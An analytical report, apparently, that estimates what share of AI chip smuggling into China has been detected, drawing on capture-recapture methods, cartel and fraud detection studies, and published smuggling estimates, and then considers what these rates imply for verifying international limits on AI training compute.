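### Seizures compared with supply

For illegal drugs, analysts can calculate a seizure rate by dividing the amount police and customs seize by the estimated total supply. Governments and the United Nations use satellite images to measure fields of coca and opium poppy, then estimate how much of each drug the harvest could yield. If the estimated supply is 1,000 tonnes and authorities seize 200, the seizure rate is 20 percent.

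The supply estimate is the weak part. If the true harvest could be anywhere from 800 to 1,600 tonnes, the rate could be anywhere from 12.5 to 25 percent. Purity also matters, because 200 tonnes of heavily diluted cocaine may contain only 100 tonnes of the drug.

Analysts can also estimate supply from consumption, by asking people how much they use and adding what authorities seized. Suppose users report consuming 300 tonnes and authorities seize 200. Estimated supply is then 500 tonnes, and the seizure rate is 40 percent. If users report only half of what they consume, true consumption is 600 tonnes, supply is 800 and the seizure rate falls to 25 percent.

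Seizure rates measure the share of drugs intercepted, so they leave out drugs that police learn about only after they are sold. A similar measure for controlled exports would miss much of the known diversion, because it was discovered after the goods arrived.

Total production is easier to estimate for controlled exports than for drugs. It is known fairly well because manufacturers make the goods legally and record what they sell. It is harder to estimate how much reached forbidden buyers, which factory records cannot show.

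### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond with a method called capture–recapture, which in principle also works for smuggling schemes. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Let N be the unknown number of schemes. Prosecutors know of n1 schemes, reporters know of n2, and m schemes are on both lists. If the lists are independent and every scheme is equally likely to be on a given list, the share of the reporters' schemes that prosecutors know about should be close to the share of all schemes that prosecutors know about:

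m / n2 = n1 / N

and so

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose prosecutors know of 20 schemes, reporters know of 15, and six are on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 15 / 6, or 50 schemes in total. Together the lists contain 29 different schemes (20 + 15 − 6), so the detection rate is 29 / 50, or 58 percent.

When the overlap is small, a difference of one scheme changes the estimate a lot. With five shared schemes instead of six, N would be 60, and with seven it would be 43. If no scheme were on both lists, the formula would give no estimate.

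Errors in the assumptions can distort the estimate more. Suppose reporters learned of three of the six shared schemes by reading indictments. Those three aren't evidence of how well reporters find smuggling on their own, so they should come off the reporters' list. That leaves 12 schemes on the list, three of them shared, and the estimate rises to 80. Reporters could also make the overlap too small by dropping schemes that prosecutors had already made public. If they found 15 schemes but published nothing on four of the six shared ones, the formula would give 20 × 11 / 2, or 110.

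Some schemes may have no chance of appearing on either list. A front company that never advertises, employs only relatives and buys through countries with closed customs records might escape both groups. If 70 such schemes existed in addition to the 50, the lists would not change and the formula would still give 50.

| Problem with the lists | Formula gives | True number | Apparent detection rate | True detection rate |
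|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 58% | 58% |
| Reporters took three schemes from indictments | 50 | 80 | 58% | 36% |
| Reporters left out four known schemes | 110 | 50 | 26% | 58% |
| 70 schemes could not be on either list | 50 | 120 | 58% | 24% |

Differences in size cause a similar error even when the lists share no sources. Suppose there are 100 schemes. Ten are large, with an 80 percent chance of being on each list, and 90 are small, with a 10 percent chance. Each list then has 17 schemes on average, and about seven are on both, most of them large. The formula gives about 40 schemes instead of 100 because the large schemes are much more likely to be on both lists.

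In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) applied a more elaborate version of this method to European cartels, treating each year's cases as a new catch. The data covered 492 companies, including 94 repeat offenders, that the European Commission caught in 110 cases up to 2005. He estimated that the Commission's chance of catching such a company in a given year was below 20 percent in all but three years, and often below 10 percent.

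This too is an upper limit, because the method uses only companies that the Commission caught at least once, and those it never caught were presumably harder to catch. The estimate also depends on what companies do after they are caught. Ormosi estimated that a company had only a 29 percent chance of remaining catchable into the year after it was caught, compared with 88 percent in other years. The rest may have stopped colluding, closed or learned to hide better, but the data do not distinguish among these.

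Capture–recapture also requires marks that last. Ormosi had to track companies that changed their names, and smugglers change names on purpose. If an owner closes one front company in Hong Kong and opens another, a single scheme can look like two. Court papers also use labels such as "Company-1", so a researcher may not know whether prosecutors and reporters are describing the same buyer. Missed matches make m too small and the estimated total too large.

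A count of schemes also doesn't measure their size. Davies and Ormosi instead used simulations to estimate the economic harm from cartels. By their estimate, undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm, so authorities detect at most a third of the total.

### Which comparison is closest?

None of these estimates can simply be transferred to export diversion, but some are better guides than others.

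| Rank | Comparison | Estimate | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covert export tests | No usable rate | Same goods, laws and border | Test only the purchase and the border |
| 2 | Cartels | At most 13–17% a year | Secret deals within legal trade | Customers lose money and may complain |
| 3 | Drug smuggling | Depends on the supply estimate | Physical goods and willing buyers | The goods themselves are illegal |
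| 4 | Tax evasion | Random audits find about half | False paperwork | Tax officials can demand records |
| 5 | Fraud at large companies | About a third, at most | Deliberate deception | Auditors and investors watch the accounts |

Covert tests rank first because they involve the offense itself. A larger test, with a published number of shipments, would best measure how often the border controls work, but it could not measure how often resale after delivery is detected.

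Cartels rank above drugs as a guide to diversion because cartels and diversion are both crimes that an investigator can't prove from the prices or goods alone. A customs officer who opens a crate of cocaine has found a crime, but whether a shipment of servers is illegal depends on who will use them. Similarly, a price may look normal unless someone knows that competitors agreed on it. Cartel members also profit from keeping quiet, as smugglers and their customers do. The cartel figure is probably somewhat too high for diversion, because overcharged customers have a reason to complain and buyers of smuggled chips do not.

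Tax evasion is less similar to diversion because the government can choose any taxpayer and require an answer, which BIS cannot do abroad. Tax audits are still the best evidence on how much a competent inspector misses.

The fraud estimate ranks last because it comes from large public companies, which have to publish accounts and pay outsiders to check them. Its main attraction is that it is a share of all offenses rather than a yearly chance. Dyck and colleagues found that a larger share of fraud goes undetected at smaller companies. Their measure based on shareholder lawsuits gave detection rates of 29 percent for smaller public companies and 47 percent for large ones. A private front company with five employees has no shareholders to sue it, so its chance of detection is probably lower still. The one-third figure is a better guide to schemes that need help from inside a large manufacturer,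 where auditors and compliance staff have some chance of noticing.

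## What share of AI chip smuggling is detected?

Three groups of researchers have estimated how many AI chips smugglers have moved into China, a total that court files can't provide. Dividing the computing capacity in the known cases by an estimated total gives a detection rate. The calculation that depends least on an assumed detection rate gives about 22 percent, but the inputs are so uncertain that the rate could be anywhere from 7 to 66 percent. The researchers do not publish detection rates as findings, so the percentages in this section come from dividing their figures.

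### Counting the sellers

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The true number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist started by estimating how many distributors sell smuggled chips. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 and verified 25 of them. Some distributors run several online shops and others don't advertise, so Grunewald and Fist assumed that there were between 38 and 150. They also assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or roughly 200 to 12,000 a year.

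The second assumption, how many chips each vendor sells, matters more. With 75 vendors, the total is 15,000 chips a year if each sells 200 and 900,000 if each sells 12,000. News reports suggested an average near 200, but they also described single deals for 2,000 chips or more, and a few vendors making deals that large would account for most of the market.

The model also includes a second pathway, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips for their own data centers and send some of them to China. Grunewald and Fist assume one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They put the chance that smugglers were using both pathways in 2024 at only 20 percent. The allegations about Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed, both of which were buying chips by then, look much more like the second pathway than the first,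 so if they are true, 20 percent was too low.

As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for servers, with an average stock of about 1,200 chips, and 75 for individual chips, with an average of about 400. That implies a total stock of roughly 98,000 chips. But only some sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to be advertised. The researchers' earlier forecast is another reason for caution. In October 2023 they saw a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate was 11 times that number.

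ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, extends the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips to 2025. It counts each of those chips as one H100 and adds a simulated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, for a total of 452,000. Because this total includes the CNAS figure, it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

### Epoch AI's two routes

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these points.

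The diversion route begins with 12 entries for alleged smuggling, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. It then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light. The middle of each assumed range shows how this works:

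1. Between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, so count 106,000 of 141,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did, so count 55,000 of 111,000.
3. Add about 28,000 for the other entries, which makes roughly 190,000.
4. Assume that 80 percent of what has been alleged is accurate, which leaves 152,000.
5. Divide by a detection rate of 24.5 percent, which gives about 620,000.

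Epoch AI's simulation draws thousands of random values for each input instead of using the middle, and its median is somewhat lower, at 530,000.

The resale route follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller. Epoch AI used a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers for 2025 because reporters had published fewer counts that year. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban raised demand. The Financial Times had reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the total to include the rest, which gave a median estimate of 700,000.

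| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion route | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale route | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

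Epoch AI combined the routes by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion. Both routes occasionally produce very high totals, which pull the average up, so the combined median is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting. Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one route is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors in the two routes are independent, but the routes share some evidence. For example, both sets of cases include the brokers called William and Mike. The true range is therefore probably wider than the combined one.

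Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That can be true of the world market but misleading about China, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

### Dividing the known cases by the total

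Dividing the 282,000 H100-equivalents in all the allegations by the combined median of 660,000 gives the simplest detection rate, 43 percent. The share that has led to charges depends on how the Singapore fraud case is counted. Epoch AI has separate entries for Li Ming (about 5,600 H100s) and a company called Aperia (about 10,000), and their values add up to the $390 million in that case. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty in the case, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). With both entries included, the charged cases total about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

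| What is counted | H100-equivalents | Share of the median total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations | 282,000 | 43% | 18–97% |
| Charged cases | 160,000 | 24% | 10–55% |
| Charged cases without Aperia | 150,000 | 23% | 9–52% |
| Charged cases without Super Micro | 19,000 | 3% | 1–7% |
| Charged cases without Super Micro or Aperia | 9,000 | 1.4% | 0.6–3% |

The ranges use the two ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the total and treat the case figures as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

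Without the Super Micro case, which prosecutors brought in March 2026, the charged share would be about 3 percent instead of 24. Because the share depends so heavily on one indictment, it is weak evidence of how often prosecutors catch smugglers in general. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often they catch smugglers moving a few thousand chips.

### The answer is partly an assumption

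A more basic problem is that the 43 percent is partly circular. It is calculated from Epoch AI's total, and Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to calculate that total.

Let K be the known quantity of smuggled chips and d the assumed detection rate. The estimated total is T = K / d, and therefore

K / T = d

whatever K is. In the worked example, 152,000 divided by 620,000 is 24.5 percent, exactly the rate that went in. Dividing the same 152,000 by the combined total gives 23 percent. The result was 43 percent only because the 282,000 had not been reduced for doubtful allegations and chips that may not have arrived.

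Epoch AI says it based its assumed detection rate partly on rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. The fraud figure matches the best estimate by Dyck and colleagues, who treat it as an upper limit. Epoch AI also argues that detection should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments. This is a good argument for measuring volume over several years, and the Super Micro case supports it, but it doesn't show whether the rate should be 15 percent or 50 percent.

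Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for its assumed detection rate. The main text has a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note has 10 to 60 percent. With 152,000 H100-equivalents known, a rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1.5 million, 60 percent implies about 250,000, and 80 percent implies 190,000. The discrepancy therefore affects only the low end of the total, and the published range for the diversion route is consistent with either version.

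ChinaTalk's total also depends on what investigators have found. It raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Super Micro charges. Epoch AI's list of cases gives an apparent detection rate of 37 percent before the charges (141,000 out of 380,000) and 62 percent afterward (282,000 out of 452,000). An analyst in February 2026 would have thought that more than a third of smuggling was known, without knowing about the Super Micro case, which was the largest.

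### Using the resale estimate alone

The resale-based estimate of total smuggling doesn't assume a detection rate for diversion cases, so using it to calculate one avoids most of the circularity. Dividing the 152,000 H100-equivalents known to have been smuggled by the median estimate of 700,000 gives a detection rate of 22 percent. The estimate's 90 percent range, 230,000 to 2.3 million, gives detection rates between 7 and 66 percent.

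This is close to the 25 percent that Epoch AI assumed, which mildly supports that assumption. It is stronger evidence against very low rates, because if only 5 percent of smuggling had been detected, the total would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, well above the top of the resale range. But the resale estimate also rests on guesses. Reporters can't see how many chips the largest sellers handle, and a few undiscovered sellers as large as Gate of the Era would raise the total and lower the detection rate.

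### Chips that may never have arrived

For a fair comparison, the known cases and the total must both count only chips that reached China. The next table divides the known cases by the resale median and shows how much the resulting share depends on the two largest cases. "Reduced" figures subtract Epoch AI's middle allowances for false allegations and for chips that did not reach China.

| What is counted | H100-equivalents | Share of 700,000 | Range |
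|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations, as made | 282,000 | 40% | 12% to over 100% |
| All allegations, reduced | 152,000 | 22% | 7–66% |
| All allegations, reduced, without Megaspeed | 107,000 | 15% | 5–47% |
| Charged cases, as alleged | 160,000 | 23% | 7–70% |
| Charged cases, reduced | 100,000 | 14% | 4–43% |
| Charged cases, with only $510 million of Super Micro servers | 48,000 | 7% | 2–21% |

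A detection rate can't exceed 100 percent, so if the total is as low as 230,000, some of the alleged chips can't have reached China.

Megaspeed is the most doubtful entry. Grunewald reports that after visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the 50,000 chips it had been unable to find, but it has not said how many were there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed the Blackwell chips at that site, in Shanghai. Those chips may not have come from Megaspeed's stock.

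The evidence on Super Micro is stronger. In that case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, according to Grunewald. It is hard to see where OBON could have run them. The table's $510 million figure is therefore almost certainly too low, as it covers only three weeks of a much longer scheme.

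Some chips are detected but never arrive because officials stop them on the way. The Wire China reports that the ring in the Hao Global case sought around 7,000 chips, of which 1,776 apparently arrived. Adding the other 5,200 or so to both the number detected and the total would raise the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

Recent seizures in Malaysia are small too. Customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That would be 576 chips at eight per server. A later shipment was worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Unless officials have kept much larger seizures secret, interdiction stops a very small share of the trade.

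### Charges still to come

The charged share will rise as prosecutors finish cases already open. Fortune (2026) reported in May, two months after the government announced its case against Zheng, Kelly and English, that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

How far the charged share rises will depend more on whether new indictments include another very large case than on how many there are. If prosecutors eventually double the amount of smuggling they have charged outside the Super Micro case, that would add 19,000 H100-equivalents and raise the share from 23 to 26 percent, using the figures as alleged. If they also charged someone over all of Megaspeed's missing chips, the share would reach 41 percent.

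### Can two lists settle it?

Capture–recapture, which compares two independent lists of schemes, would in principle avoid the need for an assumed detection rate.

Prosecutors have charged five schemes that allegedly moved a known quantity of chips: Super Micro, Hao Global, Janford, ALX and the Singapore case. Reporters found seven: Megaspeed, Gate of the Era and the five individual sellers. No scheme is clearly on both lists, so the formula gives no estimate. If one scheme is on both, the estimate is 35 schemes, of which 11 (31 percent) are known. If two are, the estimate is 17 or 18, of which 10 (57 percent) are known.

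The lists may well overlap in ways nobody can see. Super Micro servers were popular on the Chinese black market in mid-2025, including with Gate of the Era, and some may have come from the scheme that prosecutors later charged. Matching would be difficult even with complete records, because prosecutors mostly charge exporters while reporters mostly find sellers inside China. The same chip can pass through a scheme on each list even if the two schemes share no names. The method fails here because the lists are unsuitable, and a rate of 31 or 57 percent would be no better than a guess.

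Trade records could provide a better second list. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments without relying on prosecutors. If officials compared those shipments with their own files, the share they already knew about would be a direct estimate of the detection rate for such shipments. No such comparison is public, and one would reveal little about volume, since the 50 shipments probably held only about 400 chips. C4ADS's work on Megaspeed could not be included, because officials were already scrutinizing the company.

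### Newer evidence points to a larger total

Most of the evidence published since Epoch AI's estimate suggests that the total amount of smuggling is higher than the estimate's median. Some of this evidence comes from customs data, which requires no assumption about how much of the smuggling was found by investigators.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap because the sender has to deceive Malaysian customs, while the recipient, who may be breaking no Chinese law, has much less reason to lie. In both of the 2026 seizures, for example, the paperwork described the servers as components.

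At the ratio of price to computing capacity in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The charged cases with a known link to Malaysia (Singapore, ALX and Janford) add up to about 17,000, or roughly 10 percent of that. Adding the broker William brings the known share to 11 percent, and adding all of Megaspeed's missing chips as well would bring it to about 73 percent. This calculation doesn't use the seller counts or an assumed detection rate, but the result still depends on whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. Part of the $3.2 billion may also reflect ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries keep records.

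In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. They say that public trade statistics alone point to at least $11 billion in 2026. They note that the value of servers China records from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there, though much of that gap arises because China records goods by where they were made. The prices of servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence, because they averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

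SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts can be roughly converted to H100-equivalents for comparison with Epoch AI's. If the Super Micro servers contained 141,000 H100-equivalents and needed 100 to 150 megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.4 to 2.1 million. The $11 billion from 2026 would account for about 620,000 of those, leaving roughly 800,000 to 1.5 million through 2025. With 152,000 known, the detection rate would be 10 to 19 percent. However, the 1.5-gigawatt estimate uses private data that outsiders can't check, and some of the 2026 imports may be licensed H200s. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those had entered mainland China by November, too few to explain most of the $11 billion.

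The largest new allegation is that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, in which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald reports that two people who know her told this to The Information. The price per chip is almost the same as in the Super Micro case. If the mix of chips was similar too, the shipments contained about 420,000 H100-equivalents. That would bring the known quantity, including earlier allegations, to about 700,000, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, detected or not.

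Some of these chips may be the ones missing from Megaspeed, others may have arrived in 2026, and the two sources may be wrong. But if even half of the alleged chips exist and were not already counted, the total through 2025 was probably well above 660,000. The share that led to charges would then be lower than 24 percent, because prosecutors have charged nobody over those shipments.

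## What do these rates imply for verifying limits on AI computing?

Export rules restrict who may buy AI chips. Some researchers want governments to limit computing itself too, for instance by capping how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Each government would need to check that the others were keeping to the cap. The simplest way to break it would be to use chips that inspectors did not know about, and the record of chip smuggling is some of the best evidence on how easily someone could obtain and keep such chips.

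### What inspectors would check

Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote about checks on exported chips, think similar checks could support an international agreement. Inspectors would ask where a chip is, who owns it or has access to it, and what it is used for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, turns these questions into four tasks. Suppose a company declares a data center with 20,000 chips and says it used them to train a weather model. Inspectors have to confirm that the company trained that model, that the model complies with the rules, that the chips ran no other large job in the meantime, and that the company has no second data center.

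A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching any misuse of declared chips but only a 15 percent chance of finding a hidden data center. A careful cheat would build a hidden data center, so inspectors would catch only about 15 percent of careful cheats. Detection rates for smuggling are mainly evidence about how well inspectors would find hidden data centers.

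### The main proposals

The idea of verifying AI training through random chip inspections goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). His system would work like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records the part of the AI model that the chip is training. It stores a hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights.
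2. The chip's owner keeps a full account of every training run, including the data and settings.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored codes.
4. The owner shows which training run produced each code, and the inspector tests the answer by repeating parts of the run.

Inspectors can detect a training run from a single chip used in it, so they need to examine only a sample of chips. Shavit calculated how large the sample must be to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If the world had 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors who worked for the International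 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

The world now has more chips than that; *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate of 20.2 million. The number of inspections Shavit's method needs is proportional to the number of chips, so assuming the same chip speed, it would take about 470 inspectors, which is still a modest number for an international agency.

The calculation covers only chips on the inspectors' list. Shavit would keep the list complete by tracking each chip from the factory, but he concedes that governments may be unable to find the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold by 2023. Companies sell more untracked chips each year that tracking is delayed.

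Later proposals differ most in how they deal with this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access to data centers can often replace monitoring technology that does not exist yet. This is reassuring for known data centers, but inspectors cannot visit data centers they have not located.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) analyze several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS's summary of the same title. They suggest "digital perimeters" that record the data traffic of a group of chips. They would also use a chip registry, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers, as Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows, so they do not assume that everyone will declare their chips.

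Baker and colleagues propose six separate layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people. To find hidden chips, inspectors would follow random samples from the factory to the scrapyard. The researchers admit that existing chips "would be a challenge" for this method. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying could fill the gap without new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

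Two other plans try to account for existing chips at the start. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would gather chips into monitored facilities and use interviews and sting operations to look for any that were left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* similarly expects governments to locate "a very large percentage" of existing chips when an agreement begins. If governments found 97 percent of 20.2 million chips, about 606,000 would remain outside the system. Even at 99 percent, about 202,000 would remain.

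*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, and puts undeclared chips "fully outside of the scope". Leaving them out is reasonable, but someone else then has to solve the harder problem of finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden computing is the task most likely to fail as the limit gets lower.

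### How much hidden computing matters, and how soon?

The IAEA, which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has standards for quantity and time. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

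The time standard is based on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

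These times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors therefore visit more often where the material is closer to being usable. The quantity component of their goal is to be able to rule out the removal of a significant quantity over an accounting period, even a little at a time. The timeliness component is to rule out the sudden removal of a significant quantity during the year.

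The IAEA can accept slower detection in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity, according to an IAEA definition quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. By the same reasoning, detecting missing chips is less urgent if inspectors are confident that there is no hidden data center to put them in.

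For AI chips, the equivalent of the conversion time is how long a hidden stock would need to complete a forbidden training run. Let F be the number of operations in the run, Q the size of the stock in H100-equivalents, and r the number of operations that one H100 performs in a day. The time in days is then

t = F / (Q × r)

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it runs at 40 percent of that in practice, r is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.

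| Size of the training run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include an outright ban on runs above a certain size. The limit is 10^24 operations in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Someone with a hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the lowest limit in three days but would need eight years to exceed the highest.

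Detection as slow as in the known chip cases would be too late for the stricter limits. Detection took at most 12 to 34 months in those cases. Even if it actually took only a third as long, 10,000 hidden chips could finish at least four runs of 10^25 operations before anyone noticed. With a limit of 10^27 operations, inspectors would have years to find 10,000 chips, but only months to find 100,000.

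The computing needed for a given AI capability also falls steadily as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb will need about as much plutonium in 2036 as it does now. A stock of computing hardware that is harmless when an agreement begins may therefore be dangerous five years later. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could prevent violations of a fixed size forever, but that verification could give governments time to prepare defenses.

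How much certainty to demand is partly a political choice. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, draws this lesson from the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The two sides argued over how many inspections to allow, and each number was a judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not a scientific result. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

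### How long could a stock stay hidden?

Research on price fixing suggests that the chance of detection is at most 13 to 17 percent a year. If a hidden stock of chips has a 15 percent chance of being discovered each year, it has an 85 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 61 percent chance (0.85³) of staying hidden for three.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
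|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 54% | 46% | 10% | 2% |

To have a 90 percent chance of finding a stock within three years, inspectors would need about a 54 percent chance of finding it each year. To have the same chance of finding it within six months, they would need a yearly chance of 99 percent.

The smuggling estimates are roughly consistent with 15 percent a year, but they are too uncertain to confirm it. About 22 percent of smuggled chips have come to light, with a range of 7 to 66 percent, but that is a total over several years. If the average smuggled chip had been in China for a year and a half, the total would correspond to about 15 percent a year, with a range of 5 to 51 percent.

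Even these figures overstate how well an agreement could be verified, because a smuggling case can come to light without anyone finding the chips. Prosecutors have described how Super Micro servers left Taiwan and Southeast Asia for China, but they have not published a list of the data centers that now hold them. Inspectors enforcing a computing limit would need to find the chips, or at least identify who was using them.

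A modest chance of detection may still deter a cheat if the penalty is high enough. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a standard rule from the theory of inspections. If p is the chance of being caught, a rational actor cheats only when

p × penalty < (1 − p) × gain

If the chance of detection is 15 percent a year, a cheat who needs three years has a 39 percent chance of being caught. To deter the cheat, the penalty would have to be at least 1.6 times the gain (61 divided by 39). A fine could be that large for a company, but it is much harder to see what penalty would outweigh the gain for a government that thought the forbidden model would give it a decisive military advantage.

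### What a chip registry would add

A registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips.

Suppose the registry is complete, 3 percent of registered chips are missing from their declared locations, and an inspector always notices when a chip is missing. By the formula for random end-use checks, 76 checks give a 90 percent chance of noticing at least one missing chip. If an inspector notices a missing chip only half the time, 153 checks are needed for the same chance, which is fewer than the 174 verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024.

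This result depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry. A dangerous quantity could be a very small share of the world's chips.

| Missing chips, out of 20.2 million | Share missing | Checks for a 90% chance of noticing | If inspectors notice half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 606,000 | 3% | 76 | 153 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 464 | 930 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,650 | 9,300 |
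| 1,000 | 0.005% | 46,500 | 93,000 |

Inspectors would therefore need several thousand checks to find that 10,000 chips are missing. This is feasible because an inspector can examine many chips in a day. Location verification could screen the chips they don't check between visits.

Inspectors must sample from the whole registry. If they save on travel by examining 76 chips in one data center, they learn very little about the others. Owners can also cheat during a visit. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another site and substituting dummy fuel assemblies among the known ways to deceive its inspectors, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers for the same purpose. Inspectors would have to test chips as well as read their labels, and make same-day visits to sites that could lend each other chips.

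Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms. If 1 percent of entries are wrong because owners scrapped or moved chips without reporting it, 76 checks would find at least one missing chip more than half the time, even with no cheating. A missing chip, like a missed ping, would therefore be a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating.

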